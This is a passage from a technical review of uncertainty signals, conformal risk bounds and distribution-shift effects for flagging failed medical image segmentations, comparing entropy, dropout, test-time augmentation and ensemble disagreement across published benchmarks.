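The primary model's own softmax output is the uncertainty signal that takes the least compute. A program computes the entropy at each pixel and averages it over the image. Maganti and Gowda (2026) point out in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* that, with two classes, entropy, the top probability and the gap between the two probabilities rank pixels identically. All three depend only on how far either probability is from 0.5.

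Entropy is high along blurred edges and low where the model is confidently wrong. Shet and colleagues artificially corrupted brain scans and found that a single network's confidence barely changed, while disagreement among three networks rose by about 31% under severe blur and 23% under severe brightness distortion.

Monte Carlo dropout produces several masks from one network. During training, dropout switches off random units. Leaving it on at run time gives a slightly different mask on each run, and the variation among these masks is the uncertainty signal. All the runs share one set of trained weights, so they probably share more errors than separately trained networks do. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) also describes dropout uncertainty as diffuse, covering large regions instead of pinpointing errors.

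Test-time augmentation changes the image instead of the network. The program flips, rotates or brightens the image, segments each version, reverses any flips or rotations and compares the masks. This detects masks that depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as orientation or brightness. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, edges and thin structures such as blood vessels often vary between versions even when dropout uncertainty is moderate. But a network that mistakes a fold of the bowel wall for a polyp may make the same mistake on the flipped image.

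An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes. With S = Σ(eₖ + 1), the probability of class k is (eₖ + 1)/S and the uncertainty is K/S. For two classes with no evidence, both probabilities are 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With evidence of 50 for each class, the probabilities are still 0.5 but the uncertainty is only 0.02. In principle, one run can therefore distinguish an unfamiliar image from an ambiguous one. However, the network learns to produce evidence from the training images, and nothing forces it to produce less evidence for an image unlike any of them. None of the three main benchmarks below tested an evidential network, so they don't show how it compares with disagreement.

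Distance tests measure how unusual an image is. They take the network's internal features f for the image and compare them with the average μ and covariance Σ of the features of the training images:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little. It can flag images from an unfamiliar scanner even when every model agrees on a wrong mask. However, Zenk and colleagues point out that all images from a new hospital are technically unfamiliar, while only some of their masks fail, and that masks for familiar images can fail too.

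Reconstruction tests redraw the input image. Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero (2026), in *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, add a branch that redraws the scan from the network's internal features. They then segment the redrawn scan and compute the Dice score between its mask and the original scan's mask. Image resynthesis, which *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes in its comparison of methods, generates an image from the predicted mask alone. If the mask leaves out an animal on the road, the generated image shows an empty road and differs from the photograph.

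A quality network takes an image and a mask and predicts the mask's Dice score. It can detect a confident failure if it was trained on similar ones, so its training needs labelled masks of widely varying quality. Maganti and Gowda trained simpler models to predict which pixels were wrong, using uncertainty, confidence and local image statistics. When reviewers could check 20% of pixels, these models caught more of the wrong pixels than the uncertainty score alone in 16 of 18 comparisons. In one comparison on polyps, the share caught rose from 58% to 87%.

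The signals also differ in cost:

| Signal | Extra training | Segmentation runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | none | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | none if the network already uses dropout | 5 to 50 |
| Test-time augmentation | none | 4 to 50 |
| Evidential output | retraining with a different loss | 1 |
| Feature distance | none, but needs features of the training images | 1 |
| Reconstruction | an extra branch | 2 |
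| Quality network | one network | 1, plus the quality network |
| Ensemble | 2 to 9 more networks | 3 to 10 |

The ranges for dropout, augmentation and ensembles are the settings used in the studies in this section.

### Six medical datasets

The benchmark by Zenk and colleagues, which appeared in *Medical Image Analysis* in 2025, is the broadest of these comparisons. Most of its test sets differ from the training data in a realistic way:

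| Data | Test images | Change from training |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, single slices | 1,565 | artificial corruptions in four fifths of the images |
| Brain tumour, MRI | 100 | many more low-grade tumours |
| Heart, MRI | 450 | three new scanner manufacturers |
| Prostate, MRI | 92 | new institutions |
| COVID-19 lung lesions, CT | 109 | new institutions |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 122 | none |

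Zenk and colleagues' main measure was AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. As in the comparison of seed and fold ensembles, this is the error (1 − Dice) of the accepted masks, averaged over all thresholds. ("Coverage" in this name means the acceptance rate.) Lower is better:

| Masks from | Signal | Brain slices | Brain | Heart | Prostate | Lung | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
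| Ensemble | Pairwise Dice | 0.076 | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.084 |
| Ensemble | Quality network | 0.096 | 0.110 | 0.131 | 0.302 | 0.298 | 0.091 |
| Ensemble | Average entropy | 0.089 | 0.166 | 0.138 | 0.234 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| Ensemble | Mask shape | 0.120 | 0.225 | 0.193 | 0.258 | 0.374 | 0.147 |
| Dropout | Pairwise Dice | 0.081 | 0.113 | 0.128 | 0.248 | 0.251 | 0.089 |
| One network | Average entropy | 0.151 | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.273 | 0.365 | 0.161 |
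| One network | Feature distance | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.337 | 0.285 | 0.151 |

The mask-shape signal comes from a network that learned what reference masks look like. It doesn't use the image, so it can't detect when a well-shaped mask is around the wrong structure.

Pairwise Dice between the five ensemble members had the lowest AURC on all six datasets. The top four rows use the same masks, so they differ only because of the signals. Rows with different masks are harder to compare because an ensemble's masks are also slightly better.

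Dropout with pairwise Dice came close to the ensemble on every dataset and beat the ensemble's average entropy on all but prostate. Comparing whole masks therefore seems to have mattered more than training separate networks. Entropy did poorly partly because it was averaged over the whole image. Counting entropy only inside the predicted object lowered the ensemble's result on brain scans from 0.166 to 0.125, but raised it on lung scans from 0.331 to 0.361.

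The quality network almost matched disagreement on the brain and kidney scans but did much worse on prostate and lung. The prostate training set had only 26 scans, which may be too few to learn what a bad mask looks like. Feature distance was mediocre at detecting failures, but it ranked first on most datasets when Zenk and colleagues tested how well it detected images from a new source.

### A ranking that changes with the tolerated risk

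Rimez and colleagues compared four uncertainty signals on tumours in the brain, pancreas, lung and abdomen. They used an ensemble of ten networks, dropout with 20 runs, test-time augmentation with 8 versions of each image, and their reconstruction method. For the first three, they measured certainty as the average Dice score between the combined mask and each separate mask.

Instead of averaging over all thresholds, they chose a quality limit Q and a risk tolerance R and counted two outcomes:

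- gain = accepted outputs with Dice of at least Q / all outputs
- risk = accepted outputs with Dice below Q / all outputs

The risk is the undetected-failure rate. The best threshold gives the highest gain while keeping the risk at or below R.

On the abdominal scans, the ensemble ranked first by rank correlation, average Dice and AURC. But across the datasets, the comparison between signals depended strongly on Q and R, so a clinic can't choose a signal from a summary over all thresholds. With R at 3% and Q at 0.7, the gain on brain tumours was above 50%. Raising Q to 0.8 cut it to 40% or less. For the pancreas, most combinations of model and signal had a gain below 3%, so the accepted outputs could include as many failures as good masks.

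One example in the paper uses augmentation on the abdominal scans, with Q at 0.7 and R at 5%. The lower confidence bound on the gain was 27%. The paper summarises this as "Less than 5% of automated segmentations will have a Dice < 0.7." But the 5% limit applies to all outputs, including those sent to review. If the system accepts 27% of outputs correctly and another 5% wrongly, selective risk is 5/(27 + 5), or about 16%. To keep selective risk below 5% with the same gain, the undetected-failure rate would have to stay below about 1.4%.

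The 5% limit is also not a conformal guarantee. Rimez and colleagues apply it to the risk observed on the images used to set the threshold, without counting the new image as an extra failure. With 100 images, their rule permits 5 accepted failures, while conformal risk control permits 4. They resample the images to get cautious estimates of the gain and of the accepted masks' Dice, but not of the risk.

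### Comparisons that disagreement lost

Maganti and Gowda found that the best signal depends on the dataset. They measured how well each signal ranked wrong pixels above correct ones within an image, and compared five-network ensembles with six-version augmentation. The table uses the variance of the predictions as the score:

| Data | Training images | Augmentation, ROC-AUC | Ensemble, ROC-AUC |
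|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE, retinal vessels | 16 | 0.858 | 0.806 |
| FIVES, retinal vessels | 520 | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| ISIC, skin lesions | 1,686 | 0.867 | 0.896 |
| Kvasir-SEG, polyps | 650 | 0.897 | 0.908 |

The difference on the polyp images was not statistically significant. The ensemble was clearly worse only on DRIVE, which had very few training images. It did better on the other retinal vessel dataset, so the type of image is probably not the reason. These results are for pixels and may not apply to flagging whole images. Guarino and colleagues note that rejecting only part of a mask has limited practical benefit, because a specialist must still look at the image.

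Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, tested flags for whole scans. They trained networks on each of two brain tumour datasets, BraTS and UTSW, and tested them on both. Their new signal uses one network and rests on the idea that the mean and standard deviation of each internal feature carry information about the scanner:

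1. Standardise each feature of the new scan by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ.
2. Give it the mean μ′ and standard deviation σ′ of a training scan, so that F becomes σ′(F − μ)/σ + μ′.
3. Produce a new mask from the altered features and compute its Dice with the original mask.
4. Repeat with up to four training scans. A low average Dice means that the mask depends on the scanner's style.

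Averaged over the four combinations of training and test data, the results were:

| Signal | Networks | ROC-AUC | Failures caught when reviewing 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.836 | 56.2% |
| Test-time augmentation | 1 | 0.863 | 65.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3 | 0.872 | 65.2% |
| Feature swap | 1 | 0.873 | 63.8% |
| Feature swap and entropy | 1 | 0.891 | 67.4% |

The combined signal was also faster, taking 0.72 seconds with a single training scan against 1.06 for the ensemble. But its lead in detecting failures is small. Le and colleagues defined the worst 20% of masks as failures, so it would catch only about four more of the 200 failures in 1,000 scans than the ensemble would. They also chose the combination on the same benchmark they used to test it, and acknowledge that it needs independent validation.

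Plain entropy scored higher than disagreement in only one of the four combinations, networks trained and tested on UTSW (0.905 against 0.852). When networks trained on BraTS were tested on UTSW scans, disagreement scored higher (0.899 against 0.807). Entropy may therefore be good enough for some familiar data, but it is risky if the scanner could change.

Le and colleagues combined two signals by averaging each scan's ranks within the test batch. A conformal threshold for single scans needs a score that doesn't depend on other new scans, so they also ranked each scan against a fixed, held-out set from the training source, and the results changed little. A team can calibrate this version of the score in the usual way if it keeps the fixed set separate from the calibration set.

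Comparisons outside medicine are also inconclusive. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) found that an ensemble of four networks beat dropout with ten runs on driving images, at deciding which pixels to accept and at detecting unfamiliar objects. *U-SEG* (2026) found that no uncertainty measure was best overall. Entropy was best at detecting failures when the task included separating individual objects, and mutual information was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

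### A conformal interval for the quality of a mask

Another approach estimates the Dice of each mask directly. Reverse classification accuracy treats the new mask as if it were correct, uses it to segment other images, and checks the results against known labels. In its usual form it takes about a minute per image. Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues (2025), in *ConfIC-RCA*, reduce this to under a second and add a conformal interval. They need no second model trained for the task, because they use a general model, UniverSeg or SAM 2, that can copy a segmentation task from a single example:

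1. Give the general model the new image and its predicted mask as the example.
2. Let it segment 32 similar reference images that experts have already labelled, and compute the Dice for each one.
3. Take the 30th and 90th percentiles of these values as a rough range for the new mask's Dice.
4. On the calibration set, measure how far each mask's true Dice falls outside its own rough range. The measurement is negative if it falls inside.
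5. Take q from these measurements by the usual rule, and widen the new range by q at both ends.

If the rough range is 0.70 to 0.84 and q is 0.06, the interval is 0.64 to 0.90. Suppose a Dice below 0.6 is a failure, and the system accepts a mask if the lower end of its interval is at least 0.6 and flags it otherwise. Any accepted failure then has a true Dice below its interval. With 90% intervals, the true Dice falls outside the interval for at most 10% of all outputs, so the undetected-failure rate is at most 10%. Selective risk can be higher, as in the example from Rimez and colleagues.

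The method could also detect errors that all the models in an ensemble share, because it checks the mask against expert labels on other images. If the mask outlines the wrong organ, the general model will probably outline the wrong organ in the reference images too, and the Dice will be low. Cosarinsky and colleagues compared the method with dropout and augmentation, both scored by average entropy, but not with separately trained ensembles. On liver scans, the correlation between estimated and true Dice was 0.97 for the method with SAM 2, 0.82 for augmentation and 0.77 for dropout.

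These correlations probably overstate how well the method works. Cosarinsky and colleagues produced masks of all qualities by saving networks at different stages of training, including early ones. Telling a half-trained network's mask from a good one is easier than finding the rare failures of a finished model. An interval calibrated on this mixture also has no coverage guarantee for the finished model's masks alone.

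Coverage with SAM 2 ranged from 82.1% to 94.8% across ten datasets, against a target of 90%. Cosarinsky and colleagues suggest that the calibration and test data were not exchangeable. Repeated images may also have added noise. The lowest coverage was on PH2, a set of 200 skin images. One tenth of the data supplied 177 calibration masks, so each image probably appeared about nine times with different masks. The calibration set would then be equivalent to between 20 and 177 independent examples.

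In another experiment on liver scans, coverage was 54% with 200 calibration masks and 78% with 1,000. The paper attributes the difference to calibration size, but the conformal guarantee holds on average for a calibration set of any size. With 200 exchangeable examples, coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so the 54% coverage must have another cause. The smaller sets may have come from only a few patients.

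### What summary metrics leave out

ROC-AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, averages over all thresholds, but a flag uses only one. Suppose signal A ranks 90% of failures above every acceptable output and scatters the other 10% at random among them. Signal B places all failures evenly within the top 10% of the acceptable outputs' scores. Both have a ROC-AUC of 0.95, but they cause very different workloads:

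| Signal | Acceptable outputs flagged, 10% of failures missed | Acceptable outputs flagged, 2% missed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 80% |
| B | 9% | 10% |

If the models share some errors, disagreement tends to resemble signal A, which can look excellent at a loose limit and become useless at a strict one. Maganti and Gowda found a milder version of this problem. In four of nine comparisons between augmentation and plain softmax scores, the signal with the higher ROC-AUC did not catch more errors when reviewers could check 20% of pixels.

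ROC-AUC also does not depend on how often the primary model fails. A flag that misses 10% of failures and flags 10% of acceptable outputs has a selective risk of 0.7% when 6% of outputs fail, and 4.5% when 30% fail.

AURC depends on mask quality, so a better segmentation model can lower it even if the uncertainty signal hasn't improved. It also gives equal weight to every acceptance rate, including rates that no clinic would use.

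Rank correlation weights all swaps between neighbouring ranks equally. Zenk and colleagues give an example with four masks whose errors are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Swapping the first two lowers Spearman's rank correlation exactly as much as swapping the last two. But if the system accepts only the top-ranked mask, the first swap raises the accepted mask's error from 0.1 to 0.5, while the second leaves it unchanged.

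All three metrics can also leave out the worst failures. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) computes its scores inside each predicted structure, so a structure that the model misses completely has no score. The paper excludes these cases from its detection metrics and reports them separately as undetectable failures. Without that separate count, a model could appear safer because it missed more structures.

The share of outputs flagged is also not enough to compare signals. In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), three programs outlined the hippocampus, a small brain structure. Filtering by entropy excluded 35% of the masks, while filtering by variance or mutual information excluded about 26%. Flagging fewer masks saves work, but it is an advantage only if the signal misses no more failures.

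A useful report therefore gives the results at the threshold that the system will use. The example below assumes a separate test set of 1,000 images with the same counts as the earlier example for a 1% undetected-failure limit. The last three rows are also invented:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition and number of failures | Dice below 0.5; 60 of 1,000 |
| Bounded rate and its limit | undetected-failure rate, 1% |
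| Calibration data | 1,000 images from 1,000 patients |
| Outputs flagged | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Undetected-failure rate | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) |
| Missed-failure rate | 9 of 60 (15%; 95% interval 7% to 27%) |
| Selective risk | 9 of 800 (1.1%) |
| False-flag rate | 149 of 940 (16%) |
| Failures with no predicted object | 12, of which 2 accepted |
| Outputs flagged by softmax entropy at the same limit | 310 of 1,000 |
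| Extra cost of disagreement | one more network, 0.2 seconds per image |

In this example, the referee model saves 110 reviews per 1,000 images compared with entropy. At two minutes per review, that is a little under four hours of a specialist's time, which the team can weigh against the cost of training and running another network.

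## What happens when the data change

Every bound so far assumes that new images are exchangeable with the calibration images. A new scanner, a different group of patients or a dirty lens can break that assumption, and then the proofs no longer apply. The actual error rates may still stay close to their limits, or they may be several times higher. The outcome depends mostly on whether the primary model fails more often and whether the models disagree more:

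| Failures | Disagreement | False-flag bound | Missed-failure bound | Undetected-failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | usually holds | usually holds | usually holds |
| More | Higher on the failures | holds | holds | can break |
| More | Same | holds | breaks | breaks |
| Same | Higher | breaks | holds | holds |
| Any number | So high that nearly everything gets a flag | breaks | holds | holds |

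"Holds" here means that the real rate probably stays within its limit, not that a theorem still guarantees it. Selective risk has no column because it can exceed its limit whenever failures become more common.

### When only the failure frequency changes

Suppose a hospital starts treating more patients whose scans its model already handles badly. The model fails more often, but its failures and its acceptable outputs each resemble those it produced before.

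The missed-failure bound still provably holds after this change. The threshold comes from the calibration failures alone, and the proof depends only on how a new failure ranks among them, so it doesn't matter how often failures occur. The false-flag bound also holds, because it depends only on how acceptable outputs rank among themselves.

The undetected-failure rate does depend on the frequency. If π is the share of outputs that fail, m the missed-failure rate and f the false-flag rate, then:

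- undetected-failure rate = π · m
- share of outputs flagged = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f

With m = 10% and f = 5%, a rise in failures from 5% to 30% of images has these effects:

| Rate | 5% of images fail | 30% of images fail |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| False-flag rate | 5% | 5% |
| Undetected-failure rate | 0.5% | 3% |
| Selective risk | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Share flagged | 9.3% | 30.5% |

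If a system had a 1% limit on undetected failures, its rate would have been well below that limit before the change and about three times the limit afterwards.

Statisticians call a change in class frequencies alone label shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule for prediction sets with a separate threshold for each class, which is that each class keeps its coverage as long as its old and new examples are exchangeable. In a controlled test that changed only the class frequencies, coverage stayed close to the target for every class. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Classification Under Label Shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) had shown that label shift lowers coverage under the ordinary method, and corrected for it by reweighting the calibration data using unlabelled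 new data.

A similar correction works for a flag. Rearranging the formula for the share flagged gives π = (share flagged − f)/(1 − m − f). If the team has measured m and f well and 30.5% of new outputs are flagged, it can estimate that 25.5/85, or 30%, are failures, without labelling any of them. But if the flags rose because acceptable outputs now disagree more, the formula gives a badly wrong answer.

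The mix of failures often changes too. Suppose 90% of a hospital's failures are blurred scans and 10% are unusual tumours, and the flag misses 5% of the first kind and 55% of the second. Its overall miss rate is then 10%. If unusual tumours come to make up half of all failures, the overall rate rises to 30%, even though the flag still misses the same share of each kind.

### When neither rises

Many changes are harmless. For example, a software update may make every scan slightly brighter without affecting the masks, so the old threshold still works.

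The bounds can also hold when a change in the data makes failures easier to distinguish from acceptable outputs. If new failures tend to have higher disagreement than the calibration failures, the system misses fewer of them than the bound allows. If new acceptable outputs tend to have lower disagreement than the calibration ones, the system raises fewer false flags.

The total numbers of flags and failures can stay the same even when a system starts missing more failures. Suppose a system flags 92 of 1,000 outputs: 54 of the 60 failures and 38 acceptable outputs. After the data change, it might flag 20 of 60 failures and 72 acceptable outputs. Both totals are the same, but the share of failures it misses has risen from 10% to 67%.

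### When both rise

A flag is most useful when unfamiliar images cause more failures and also make the models disagree. The polyp study of Gupta and Singla is encouraging because its test images all came from outside the primary model's training dataset. But it doesn't show whether a threshold calibrated on familiar images would have worked on these.

The immediate problem is workload. In the example above, if a clinic processes 1,000 images a week, its weekly review queue would grow from about 93 images to 305, and any bound on the share of all outputs flagged would no longer hold. If the reviewers can handle only 100, someone may raise the threshold to shorten the queue, but this gives up the bound on missed failures when failures have become more common. It would be safer to stop using the model on the affected images until the team has retrained it or found more reviewers.

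### When failures rise and nothing warns

Disagreement cannot detect an error that all the models make in the same way, such as the shared empty masks in the polyp study. Suppose three models measure a lesion as 12, 13 and 14 mm wide. If a new scanner makes all three underestimate by 5 mm, the measurements become 7, 8 and 9 mm, and their spread is unchanged. In general, if each model's error is a shared part c plus its own part u, two models' measurements differ by u₁ − u₂, because c cancels out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a more general version for groups of automated judges, and concludes that their scores cannot reveal a shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions.

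Models can agree on many wrong answers when the data change. Outside computer vision, *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) used three classifiers to recognise machine faults from sensor signals under operating conditions left out of training. All three agreed on only 1,655 of 5,859 signals, and 28.7% of those unanimous answers were wrong. A system that sent every disagreement to review would have sent 72% of all signals and still accepted about 475 errors.

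The non-peer-reviewed preprint *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) describes a case where a conformal bound failed without warning. It uses three public databases of retina photographs, taken with different cameras in different populations. Conformal risk control set a threshold on one network's pixel probabilities so that the mask would miss at most 15% of vessel pixels on average. When the threshold from one database was used on a harder one, the masks missed 27%. The system still reported the 15% limit, and detecting the violation would have required labels from the new site. The study used pixel probabilities as its signal, not model disagreement, so it doesn't show how often disagreement flags fail this way.

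The preprint also proves that rescaling the network's probabilities before calibration cannot help. If the same increasing function transforms every score, the calibrated threshold moves with the scores, and the system selects the same pixels. The same is true of a disagreement score, so taking its logarithm or dividing it by 10 won't make an old calibration set suit data from a new hospital.

People can also alter images deliberately to mislead a model. Networks trained on similar data often respond alike, so one alteration may mislead both the primary model and the referee and leave their disagreement low. Calibration on ordinary images doesn't protect against this, because an attacker chooses images to defeat the system and can adapt after each recalibration. *Segmetron* (Bohoran, Parke and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theory of classifiers that may decline to answer. The theory's guarantees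 cover even hostile test images, but they assume that some model in a limited family is always right, which is hard to verify for a large network. Controlling who can alter the images and having people check some outputs regardless of their score don't depend on that assumption.

### When disagreement rises alone

The corrupted brain scans of Shet and colleagues come close to this case, because disagreement rose 31% under severe blur while Dice fell only slightly. If a clinic's images became blurred in the same way, a threshold calibrated on sharp images would flag many good masks.

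Suppose the threshold is 0.20, and 5% of acceptable outputs score above it. If every score rises by 31%, outputs that used to score above 0.153 now exceed the threshold. If 8% of acceptable outputs used to score between 0.153 and 0.20, the false-flag rate rises from 5% to 13%. The bounds on missed and undetected failures still hold, because the failures' scores have also risen.

These extra flags can still do harm, because reviewers who see one good mask after another may begin to approve them without looking closely and miss a correctly flagged failure. The flags may also be harder to act on. Shet and colleagues found that disagreement became less reliable for locating errors in the scan as the corruption grew more severe.

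Disagreement can also rise because only the referee has become worse. If a hospital retrains its primary model for a new scanner but keeps the old referee, the referee may fail on scans that the primary model handles well. The fix is to improve the referee and recalibrate rather than loosen the old referee's threshold.

### When almost everything gets a flag

In the extreme case, a change in the data pushes nearly every score above the threshold. The limits on missed and undetected failures still hold, but only because people now review almost everything.

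Recalibration can lead to the same result if the new calibration set contains many shared errors. Paul and colleagues describe a similar problem with their learned error map. In one ultrasound image, the model marked a lesion that wasn't there, and the map assigned low risk to the inside of the false lesion. They conclude that the map was at fault and that no threshold could have fixed such cases without flagging much of the image.

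Flagging nearly everything doesn't make the few accepted outputs reliable. An example comes from *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, a 2026 study of street scenes that cyclists filmed in Lisbon. It uses the uncertainty of a single evidential network rather than disagreement between models. For each predicted class, the method picks the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted calibration pixels, or selective risk, within a target. Although the paper claims a finite-sample guarantee, the rule lacks one even on images like those used for calibration, because it has neither the +1 correction of conformal risk control nor the significance tests of Learn then Test.

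The study also tested people, cars and buses in COCO photographs. With a 1% target and the DINOv2 network, the system accepted only 2.0% of the pixels it had labelled as car. Of these accepted pixels, 16.3% were wrong, so selective risk was 16 times the target. Pixels that were both wrong and accepted made up only 0.3% of all predicted car pixels, so a 1% limit on undetected errors would have held.

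This was not a clean test of an old threshold on new data, because the Lisbon classes were path, object and background, so the networks must have been adapted to recognise cars, and the COCO thresholds are different too. The paper's tables also conflict. One implies that at least 2.9% of DINOv2's predicted bus pixels were correct, while another gives 0.1%. On the Lisbon images, the SegFormer network supposedly accepted 99% of its predicted path pixels and got 98% of those wrong, although 93% of all its predicted path pixels were right. Two other models, YOLOv8 and SAM, produced the Lisbon reference masks, and people checked only some of them, so an error that those models share with the tested networks would count as correct.

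### Counting flags

The simplest way to notice a change is to count flags, which takes no labels. If a system normally flags 5% of outputs, 400 new images should produce about 20. If the images are independent, the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. The chance of 40 or more flags is about 1 in 30,000, so a count of 40 is a clear warning.

A team could set the alarm lower, at 30 flags. With no change in the data, about 2% of batches would have 30 or more flags. If the clinic checks one batch of 400 each week, it would get about one false alarm a year.

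The count is less informative when images are related. If the 400 images come from 40 patients, with 10 images each, and flags for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the count rises to about 10. A count of 40 is then about two standard deviations above the expected 20. The normal rate of 5% is also an estimate, and an error of 1 percentage point changes the expected count by 4.

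An unusually low count is also worth investigating. With independent images, 5 flags or fewer would be nearly as unlikely as 40 or more. One possible cause is that both models have stopped detecting anything, so their empty masks agree.

A normal number of flags doesn't rule out errors that the models share. The 400 images could produce 20 flags while the models agree on the wrong mask in another 60. To detect this, someone has to check a random sample of the accepted outputs. A sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure if 3% of accepted outputs are failures, and a sample of 30 has about the same chance if 10% are.

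### Models trained to disagree

Segmetron, the method of Bohoran and colleagues, detects changes by training models to disagree on purpose:

1. Make copies of the segmentation network that is in use.
2. Train the copies further, so that they still match the labels on the training images but contradict the original network on the new, unlabelled images.
3. Count the pixels in the new images on which at least one copy contradicts the original.
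4. Repeat this 100 times with familiar images that the network didn't train on. Raise an alarm if the new count is above the 95th percentile of these familiar counts.

Like separately trained networks, the copies can disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, where the training labels constrain their outputs. With videos of the aorta, adding more copies raised the number of contradicted pixels from 32,486 to 93,942, out of about 2 million, in an unfamiliar case, but only from 6,870 to 8,292 in a familiar one.

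Bohoran and colleagues compared Segmetron with other tests on two heart MRI tasks. Each test received one new patient at a time and had a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows how often it detected the change:

| Test | Aorta | Heart chambers |
|---|---|---|
| Segmetron | 100% | 100% |
| Feature distance | 95% | 95% |
| Energy score (computed from the raw outputs) | 0% | 100% |
| Variance over dropout runs | 0% | 62% |
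| Entropy | 0% | 17% |

The variance in this table comes from one network with dropout, so it doesn't show how separately trained models would have done. On the aorta task, the uncertainty measures needed at least 50 images to detect every change.

The changes were also large. The unfamiliar aorta scans were ones on which the original network had failed, and the unfamiliar heart scans used different types of MRI sequence. Segmetron tests whether the images have changed, not whether the masks are wrong, and neither task included changed images on which the network still worked well. The results therefore don't show how often it would raise an alarm over a harmless change. A clinic that tested every patient separately would get a false alarm for about 1 in 20 familiar patients and would have to train five copies for each test.

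### What unlabelled images cannot show

More unlabelled images won't solve the remaining problem. Suppose the models agree closely on 40% of the outputs from a new hospital. Those masks may all be acceptable, or a tenth of them may be failures because doctors there count a type of tissue as tumour that every model leaves out. The images, masks and disagreement scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart. A rule that is safe in the second case must flag many good masks in the first.

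Han and colleagues study prediction sets with a coverage target for each class. They prove that, without an assumption linking the old and new data, even unlimited unlabelled images are not enough to determine the right thresholds. Any rule that meets the coverage target for every class in all possible cases must produce larger sets than necessary in some of them.

They also measured how much an overall average can hide. They calibrated on one kind of image and tested on another, with a coverage target of 90%:

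| Change | Coverage, all classes | Weakest class | Weakest class, separate thresholds | Average set size, one threshold → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean to corrupted photographs | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |
| Human actions, new sensor | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |

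When the data changed from clip art to photographs, overall coverage was well above the target, but the prediction sets left out the correct label for about four fifths of the images in one class. Separate thresholds for each class, calibrated on the old data, nearly solved that problem but made almost no difference for the new sensor. A team could not have predicted from the old thresholds alone which result it would get.

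Methods that use no new labels therefore depend on an assumption about how the data have changed. For example, *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives a lower bound on coverage for calibration with a model's own predicted labels, but the bound holds only when the change stays within a stated limit. In the eelgrass study, scaling by disagreement restored overall coverage in a new year without new labels, but this result was not guaranteed.

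### Weighting the old examples

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the mix of images has changed, but that the model's errors on any given kind of image follow the same pattern as before. It gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones. *Robust Conformal Volume Estimation in 3D Medical Images* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2024) tested it on intervals for brain tumour volume. The study used a single network that produced a narrow, a middle and a wide mask for each scan, so it did not measure disagreement between models.

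In the calibration data, 30% of patients had a glioblastoma and 70% a meningioma. In the new data, the shares were 82% and 18%. The ideal weight for each tumor type is its new share divided by its old one, so each glioblastoma in the calibration data counts 0.82/0.30 ≈ 2.7 times and each meningioma 0.18/0.70 ≈ 0.26 times.

Usually nobody knows these shares. The method then trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it gives an image a probability p of being new, the weight is w = p/(1 − p). The threshold is the smallest score at which the calibration images' cumulative weight reaches a share 1 − α of the total, where the total includes the weight of the new image itself. Lambert and colleagues trained the classifier on the segmentation network's internal features. With a target of 90%, the results on the new data were:

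| Part of the tumour | Coverage, unweighted | Coverage, weighted | Average width, unweighted → weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead tissue | 80.2% | 88.9% | 6.2 → 12.4 mL |
| Swelling | 80.6% | 85.5% | 26.2 → 32.9 mL |
| Enhancing tumour | 81.3% | 86.2% | 7.0 → 8.6 mL |

Weighting recovered at least half of the lost coverage but widened the intervals. For dead tissue, the average width doubled. The mean Dice of the dead tissue masks, the usual measure of their quality, rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on the new data, so checking Dice alone would not have revealed that the volume intervals had lost coverage.

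The method breaks down if the old and new images barely overlap. Lambert and colleagues kept the classifier's probability, p, between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights. If the classifier is almost certain every time, it gives 0.01 to each of 250 calibration images and 0.99 to the new one. The new image then has a weight of 99, while the calibration images together have about 2.5. That is only 2.5% of the total weight, and a finite threshold requires 90%, so the threshold is infinite and every new image is flagged for review.

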